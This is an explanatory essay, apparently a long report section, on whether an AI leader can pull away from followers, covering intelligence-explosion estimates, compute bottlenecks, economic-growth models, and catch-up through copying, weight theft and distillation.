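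A spending lead can make the lag longer, because extra compute speeds up research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about 9 times as much AI compute as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't divide neatly among parallel workers, so Parrack expects the 3.5-fold advantage to make research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' AI is equally capable. The research equation gives nearly the same figure with λ at 0.5, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

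Suppose two such laboratories start level and the leader, moving 1.9 times as fast, reaches its limit date after eight months. The follower gets there about seven months later. When the leader finishes, the follower's software is only about six times as efficient as at the start. If the leader's explosion took two years instead, the follower would finish almost two years after the leader. Extra chips therefore produce a shorter lag when the explosion is faster, although each month of lag matters more.

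Parrack doesn't think the United States can rely on its present lead in research, because rivals might erase it by stealing or distilling its models. The economist Parker Whitfill has also questioned the common belief that self-improvement would secure the American lead. Suppose that OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. OpenAI might prevent this by keeping its best models to itself or limiting how much outsiders can run them, but it would then earn less from them, and someone might still steal them.

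### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They then adjusted for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better prompting and fine-tuning of finished models. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, which would make an explosion likely if r stayed in that range.

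The inputs are weak. The image-recognition estimate measures research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, which ignores their skill and equipment. It also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI systems a laboratory can use as researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Eth and Davidson argue that training and running systems have become more efficient at similar rates, but they have little evidence for this.

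Later work has not settled the matter. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Their estimates across several fields fell on both sides of 1, and they considered the data on research inputs and outputs very imperfect. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts about a 60 percent chance on a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. At that pace, a follower's four-month lag would equal at least a year of progress at the old rate.

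A single value of r may also hide a second condition. If only the total amount of research labour matters, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and models efficiency and capability separately. In this model, efficiency is the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can perform at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest, and if only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

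Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for capability is based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If AI research has a mix of short and long tasks similar to the test's, each doubling automates roughly 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. That gives returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

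In simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of cases, and it is the harder one to measure, since published estimates of its growth differ about tenfold. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most important constraint.

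### Whether experiments hold it back

AIs that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other exploratory training, and 10 percent to the final training of its models. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

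How much a shortage of compute would limit AI-run research depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute produces no extra research. If σ is well above 1, plentiful AI labour can largely make up for scarce compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ with two models. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ was about 0 in the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

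The two answers reflect different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can still learn what they need from tests on small models, better software reduces the computing power each test needs, so they can run more tests every year on the same chips. If they have to test each idea at close to frontier scale, their experiments grow as frontier models do, and better software may not increase the number they can run.

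Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and work on methods that need little compute, such as fine-tuning. But Eth and Davidson concede that small experiments may reveal little about much larger systems.

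The faster progress at frontier scale reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some methods help only with a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A,T) × T, where C is capability, A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, after which a developer needs more chips to progress further. They add that developers may have found such methods because they were looking for ones that suited ever larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, developers might have looked for different methods.

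A compute bottleneck would prevent runaway growth, so the leader's advantage would stabilize much as it does when people do the research. But the bottleneck would also make chips the scarce input, and a follower short of chips could not make up for the shortage with more AI researchers.

Better data could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour or twice the compute. No laboratory has published such an experiment.

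### How much of the research AI can do

Choosing better experiments is one way to cope with a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard.

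The best of the 20 AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert 40 hours. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. The quality of the final results doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert.

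These problems were easier to score than much real research. On versions of four of them that hid the scoring method, the two models tested were about half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. The AI systems were also worse than the experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that wasn't already in the literature. They also checked about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful tenth of runs, and again found none. The human experts didn't invent any either, so the test is little evidence of who is better at invention.

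Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback can sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by early 2026. Spread over the 16 points its models had gained, this is only 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and their calculation leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments.

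Jaffe and Sherburn add that improvement to the calculation. Since December 2025, AI has become twice as efficient at using experimental compute with every 4.6-point rise on the index, or about 15 percent more efficient per point. If AI did all of a laboratory's research, this would make the feedback self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the feedback would be self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30 percent of the budget. The calculation also assumes that skill on small, well-defined problems carries over to much larger frontier experiments.

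Open-ended research has proved harder. In each of the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The human researchers who had written the paper judged the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the judges rejected both answers.

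It isn't yet clear that AI's contribution to research has sped up progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes in a 2026 report that tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August. Anthropic's own tests did show faster growth with its Mythos models. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI can do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even that much automation might only keep progress at its present rate if the remaining discoveries are hard enough.

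Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples that hang at different heights. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people found one of the deeper improvements, a method called Muon that cut training time by 21 percent. AI has also set records, such as chip software that ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. But the experts who set that problem described the AI's strategy as similar to the best human ones and better executed.

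If AI can find only the easier improvements, a leader with more AI researchers will find them first and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, chip software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only double in efficiency. The follower can find the same improvements later, so the leader's extra advantage lasts only until the follower has done so. For the gap to keep widening, AI would have to keep finding harder improvements.

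## When income and use pay for the next lead

A leader may be able to pull away even if AI never does research by itself. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy chips for the next model. The developer may also learn from heavy use how to improve the model. A 9 to 1 spending lead would then widen, because the leader's income would grow faster than the follower's. The leader pulls away only if it spends the extra income on staying ahead and that spending widens the gap faster than copying closes it.

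### Whether a leading firm outspends its challengers

Economists have mostly studied the leader's motives in races for patents. The best-known argument that a leader will outspend its rivals comes from a 1982 paper by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, which Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) compares with later models. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer both want the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more on research gets it. As an invented example, suppose the monopolist earns $100 million a year. If the newcomer won the patent, competition would leave the monopolist with $30 million and the newcomer with $40 million. The patent is therefore worth $40 million a year to the newcomer but $70 million to the monopolist, whose profit would fall by that much without it. The monopolist outbids the newcomer because competition would reduce the total profit of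 the two firms to $70 million, less than the $100 million the monopolist earns alone.

The argument assumes that the bigger spender is certain to win, that the patent keeps everyone else out, and that there is no other way into the market. None of these assumptions fits AI very well. Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the argument also fails if firms can trade patents. In that case, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race, and one firm then buys the other's patent so that they can share the monopoly profit. The market still ends up with a single producer, but it may not be the old leader.

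*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982) treats discovery as a matter of chance, where spending more only makes an early discovery likelier. Suppose a new technology would make the old one worthless and earn its owner $130 million a year. A challenger that discovers it gains the full $130 million. The monopolist gains only $30 million, because it gives up the $100 million it was already earning. It risks losing that $100 million to the challenger, but while the risk is low it has little reason to hurry. The challenger therefore spends more, and leaders tend to lose their place. Gilbert adds that this can reverse when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, and the monopolist may then invest at more than twice the challenger's rate. A leading AI developer's incentive to outspend challengers therefore depends heavily on how quickly each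 new model makes the last one unsaleable.

In both of these models, past research brings a firm no closer to the next discovery. When experience does accumulate, a tiny head start can end the race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), consider two firms that would both lose money if they both raced to the end. If the follower can never overtake the leader's experience, it knows it will have to give up eventually, so it gives up at once. A follower stays in the race if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, for example because the research comes in stages and it could finish one first, or because the leader learns of its progress only after a delay.

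A follower that stays in the race may work harder than the leader. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader coasts on its past research while the follower spends more to catch up.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms usually moves in whichever direction raises their joint payoff, meaning their combined profits less the cost of their efforts. Suppose a slightly wider gap would earn the leader another $10 million and cost the follower $4 million. The leader then has more reason to push than the follower has to resist, so the gap tends to grow. If the amounts were reversed, the follower would have more at stake and the gap would tend to shrink. There are exceptions because each firm's effort depends on where it expects the contest to go. In some of their simulations, the follower works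 harder even though every other influence favours the leader.

Evidence from real firms fits a persistent lead better than a widening one. Kiedaisch reports that the 200 firms that spent most on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's spending in 2003, and cites a review in which 25 of 33 recent studies found that innovative firms tend to stay innovative. But a firm can stay among the leaders for decades without moving further ahead. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that established firms in the hard disk industry adopted new products later than entrants did between 1981 and 1998.

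These theories also assume that competitors seek profit. A firm that is behind may leave a race that is no longer profitable, but a government that fears domination by its rival may keep spending at a loss. What the leader can afford matters more in a contest between states, and patent-race models are of little use in assessing that.

### RAND's three gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models two economies in which investment depends on income. Both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human labour in any task. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening its lead and no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage concerns incomes, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring military or political dominance.

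The model follows three gaps between leader and follower:

- Technology, x, is how good each side's AI is.
- Deployment, z, is how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware, h, is how much computing capacity each side has to run it.

Sytsma separates these gaps because a follower can close one without closing the others. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model appeared to match American models at a fraction of the cost. The release narrowed the technology gap but did not give China more data centres.

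Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The model starts with a temporary head start for the leader. Once that has faded, three equations determine how fast the gaps change each year:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

The three λs are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own, and are unrelated to the λ in the research equation. A negative value means that the gap shrinks as the follower copies or invests. At −0.15, it halves in a little under five years. A positive value means that the gap widens on its own, and the larger it is, the faster it widens. Sytsma allows a positive value only for technology, to represent AI that speeds up its own development.

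The other parameters describe how the gaps affect one another. β measures how much a leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The income gap, y, adds to the hardware gap at a rate set by μ, as the richer side builds more data centres. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows, and the leader learns only from the AI it runs.

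Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is x + z, or x + h when hardware is the limit. Slow adjustment delays the growth of the income gap, but when chips are plentiful, it cannot cause a gap to shrink that would otherwise grow.

### When the gap grows

Suppose that chips are plentiful and that the technology gap does not feed itself, so λx and λz are both negative. If the deployment gap stayed at z for a while, the technology gap would settle where learning from use exactly balanced copying, at βz divided by the size of λx. A technology gap of that size then widens the deployment gap through ρ, while the follower's own adoption narrows it through λz. The widening wins if

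βρ > λxλz

The right-hand side is positive because it multiplies two negative numbers. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It can make a lead grow even though the follower is constantly copying, provided use improves technology and technology encourages use strongly enough.

When chips are scarce, the leader can't simply deploy more AI because its AI has improved. It first has to turn higher income into more hardware. The loop runs from income to hardware, from hardware to learning, and from learning back to income. In this case the gap grows if

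βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The right side includes μ because hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware and partly offsets the follower's catching up.

In the report's "stable gap" example, the supply of chips determines whether the gap grows or shrinks. The example sets λx, λz and λh at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful chips, βρ is 0.08, which is more than λxλz at 0.0225, so the gap grows. With scarce chips, βμ is 0.01, which is less than λx(λh + μ) at 0.015, so the gap shrinks.

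The table gives the solutions to the equations for both cases, assuming capital adjusts quickly. The head start has left the leader 28 percent ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, which makes its income 65 percent higher.

| Years after the head start | Income ratio, plentiful chips | Income ratio, scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 20 | about 1,500 | 1.4 |

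The scarce-chips column applies because, in this example, the leader wants from the start to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. The gap is closing slowly, taking about 32 years to halve. If μ rose only slightly, from 0.05 to just over 0.064, the lead would grow even with chips scarce, and the shortage would protect it instead of holding the leader back. Sytsma's range for μ corresponds roughly to an economy putting between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output into AI infrastructure each year, so this would mean raising that share from about 5 to 6.5 percent.

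The μ loop assumes that higher income pays for the hardware. If investors pay for it instead, in the hope of future profits, they can also back a follower, and the loop is weaker.

### Why the simulated shares are not probabilities

Nobody has good measurements of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years, and capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

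About 20 percent of the runs converged, however long the head start was. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that ratio, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader's advantage was hardly decisive after 20 years, when it was only about 30 percent richer on average.

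Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware. Only 2 reached it through the development flywheel alone, because deployment usually ran into a shortage of chips. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

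These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. The program drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 percent of runs. Every run with a positive λx diverges, because nothing in the model can cancel the feedback. Somewhat more than half of the remaining runs converged.

The estimated chance of a 100-fold gap depends heavily on how likely self-reinforcement is. About 78 percent of the runs that assumed self-reinforcement reached that gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought self-reinforcement had only a 10 percent chance of being real would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent instead of 51 percent.

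The upper limit of 0.50 is based on guesses. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's figures for an explosion in AI software, and assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying by the follower. The calculation also supposes that only the leader has automated its research. A positive λx therefore combines self-improving AI, which the follower might also have, with the assumption that copying has already failed to keep up. That assumption is the third premise of the argument, not the second.

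The ranges for β and ρ also make a growing gap more likely. Sytsma had no evidence for either and drew both evenly from 0 to 1. As a result, about 86 percent of the draws without self-reinforcing technology meet the growth condition for plentiful chips. If learning from use were weak, with β and ρ both around 0.1, βρ would be about 0.01 and most of those gaps would close.

### What a late follower can do

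Sytsma tested whether a follower could still avoid a 100-fold gap. He took the runs that ended in one and changed the model's values to represent one of two policies, starting when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more capacity. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

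| Policy | Technology reinforces itself | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

When technology reinforced itself, denial worked better the sooner the follower began, and strong denial begun early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by little more than a year. Without self-reinforcement, an initial delay made little difference to how well strong denial worked, but weaker denial became less effective the longer the follower waited.

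The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma made their effects small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values run up to 0.50. It can therefore push λx below zero only if λx started below 0.06, which is true of 12 percent of the positive range. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from improving itself would do far better, but the model doesn't show whether such a policy exists. Denial also requires the follower or its allies to control something the leader needs.

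A more basic weakness is that the three equations have the follower close the same fraction of a gap each year, whether the leader is 10 percent or 100 times ahead. Sytsma notes in a footnote that catching up might instead become stronger as the gap widens, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Fewer starting points would then lead to divergence, and gaps that grow without limit in the present model would settle at a very large but finite size.

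That size depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. For the technology gap alone, if λx starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of x, the gap stops growing at x = 2, where the leader's technology is about 7 times as good as the follower's. If λx falls by only 0.02 per unit, growth stops at x = 5, a ratio of about 148. Both cases look like runaway growth in the early years. Copying might instead get harder as a follower falls behind, as Bostrom feared, and the gap would then grow even faster than in RAND's model.

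### One country outgrowing the world

RAND's model has two economies that don't trade with each other, and it has no third parties. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) includes both trade and third parties. It asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce almost everything. If so, that country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

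His main argument is that AGI would make economic growth accelerate. At present, more output can buy more machines but not many more workers. With AGI and robots, a country could turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output, which pays for more labour. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. (Most economists, he acknowledges, do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.)

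The essay uses this equation for each economy:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is 1.5 times as large grows 1.5 times as fast. In the table below, the leader starts with 60 percent of world output, and everyone else trades as a single bloc with 40 percent. With k set to 1/1,800, the leader grows 3.3 percent in the first year and the bloc grows 2.2 percent.

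| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 71% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 113 | 94% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

As with self-improving software, the ratio grows explosively while the lag stays at fifteen years. The share becomes overwhelming only if output doubles at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks it could eventually double in weeks.

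Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely share the benefits of each other's growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters most. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a country with a large lead in AI could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

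A country that cut itself off would also have to make everything itself. No country can make advanced chips alone, and an American economy without foreign suppliers would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that the other side would suffer too. If ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country with 60 percent of the total would still have 60 percent, and with output doubling every year it would soon make up the loss. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. The calculation assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output, which would not be true if one of them made more of the parts that nobody else can.

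Davidson considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had invented. AGI may strengthen this effect, since American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are abroad. In his example, an American AI system teaches workers in a German factory to build better robots. An American company may earn much of the profit, but the robots and the experience of making them are in Germany, where those robots then build the next generation.

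To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making some very profitable sales. The companies would lobby against it, and rivals in China might take the customers. Davidson thinks a country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks this might happen either if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chips to shut out authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to control its trade.

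A single company would find coordination easier, but it would start with far less physical capital. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and owns $1 trillion of machines and factories. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion when the monopoly ended. If capital took about a year to double after AGI, as Davidson had estimated, the company would have less than $2 trillion. He later found much faster doubling more plausible because he thought the AI available after a software intelligence explosion would be far better than the first AGI.

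A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might then split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to form the bloc at all. Davidson doubts that this would deter a single country, whose government can keep its regions together, or allies who share an ideology. But allies do fall out, and they would gain the most from leaving the bloc just after it had outgrown everyone else.

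Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the followers would then catch up. But Davidson also argues that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The first country to collect the rest could keep most of the solar system's energy even after everyone else had the same technology.

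But it isn't clear why other countries would let the leader take more than its share of space. If countries divided space in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the new resources and be no more dominant than before. Claiming space would create dominance only if the first arrival could keep the others out. Otherwise, it could only preserve a lead already gained on Earth. For example, a country with 90 percent of world output when space was divided could keep 90 percent after the followers' technology had caught up.

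## Whether followers can catch up by copying

Even if AI speeds up a leader's research, or its profits buy more and more chips, the leader pulls away only if its followers copy too slowly. RAND's model represents all copying of technology by one number. But a follower may copy a method, a finished model or only a model's behaviour, and what it still lacks afterwards depends on which it copied.

### Falling costs

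A follower can match the leader's old models without learning any secrets, because training keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years, and every nine months better methods were halving the compute needed for image recognition.

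Pilz and his co-authors separate two effects of this. The access effect lets more developers reach a given performance, because it takes less spending. The performance effect raises the performance that any budget can buy, including the largest. Together, the two rates above cut the cost of a given performance about 3.6-fold a year. If the leader spends $90 million on a model, a follower with $10 million to spend per model can match it after about 21 months. By then, the leader's $90 million buys a model that would have cost $810 million at the start. The leader is therefore as far ahead as before, and will usually be the first to discover what the next level of performance makes possible. The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits.

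This simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the better methods at once, and that nobody can use an AI model trained by someone else. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. The first two favour the follower, since in reality the biggest spenders have raised their budgets fastest and keep some of their methods secret. The third favours the leader, since followers can often use the leader's models.

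Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to every way of catching up. If a method makes both sides three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the "compute-poor" much more than the compute-rich. The gap is large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

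Followers could meet the condition by out-inventing the leader. Scarce compute pushes developers to economise, and a laboratory with small training runs can take a chance on an untried method. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas save more compute at larger scale. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Even after adjusting for purchasing power, OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch AI therefore expects developers with more compute to find new methods faster, if anything, which leaves the others to copy them.

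### Papers and people

Followers can learn a method as soon as they read a paper describing it, but the leaders now publish much less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements at the frontier were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

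Rivals can learn from even a secretive release that something is possible, and then put their effort into it. Google DeepMind released limited information about AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

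Staff who change employers can take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, emphasizes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against the belief that an AI lead can last. Abiri reports that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies in China. In a separate survey, a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within the past year. Secrecy agreements and trade-secret law can protect a particular design, but employees take their general skill and experience to their next employer.

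Neither channel clearly meets Epoch AI's condition. Researchers also leave poorer laboratories for richer ones, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders read their followers' papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if copying gave them complete training methods.

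### Finished models, published or stolen

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, anyone can run and modify the model. Followers get a finished capability in the time it takes to download a file. They avoid the cost of training but need chips to run the model, and they don't get the experiments or expertise they will need to build their next one.

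Abiri notes that developers released about 66 percent of 2023's foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly, up from 44 percent the year before. This share is a poor guide to whether the most advanced models are open, because one withheld model may be better than all the published ones. The supply of open models also depends on company strategy. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards keeping its best model closed. Baidu moved towards open release after DeepSeek published R1. Many open models now come from Chinese laboratories, so the leader can also learn from its followers' models.

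A follower could steal the leader's best model, even one the leader has never sold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from doing this. They cite a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within months.

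A rival that steals the leader's model weights, and can run the model and improve on it, starts level with the leader on the day of the theft but still has only its own chips. With a ninth of the leader's compute, it can run about a ninth as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the leader soon pulls ahead and the rival has to steal again to catch up. Stolen methods save a rival less work than stolen weights, but they may be easier to get. In 2023, for example, intruders took internal details of OpenAI's technology.

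### What distillation can transfer

Distillation comes closest to meeting Epoch AI's condition. It helps only followers, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Distillation is also quick and needs little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

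The amount of compute that distillation saves varies a great deal with the skill. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a set of mathematics problems, the distilled models matched models with more than a hundred times as much pre-training compute (the compute for the first and longest stage of training), but on difficult science questions they matched models with only several times as much. Shrinking the model also lowers scores more on some tests than on others. The smallest copy, with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters as R1, got 84 percent of the mathematics problems right, compared with 97 percent for R1, but only 34 percent of the science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1.

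A distilled model may therefore look better on popular tests than it is in general. Broad reasoning ability is also hard to get from copied answers alone. The model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, which takes compute and suitable practice tasks. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

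### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

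NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published that September, accuses six firms of industrial-scale distillation, adding StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's newer name) to the four that Anthropic had named. The three American agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these firms' model development and think the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from American models.

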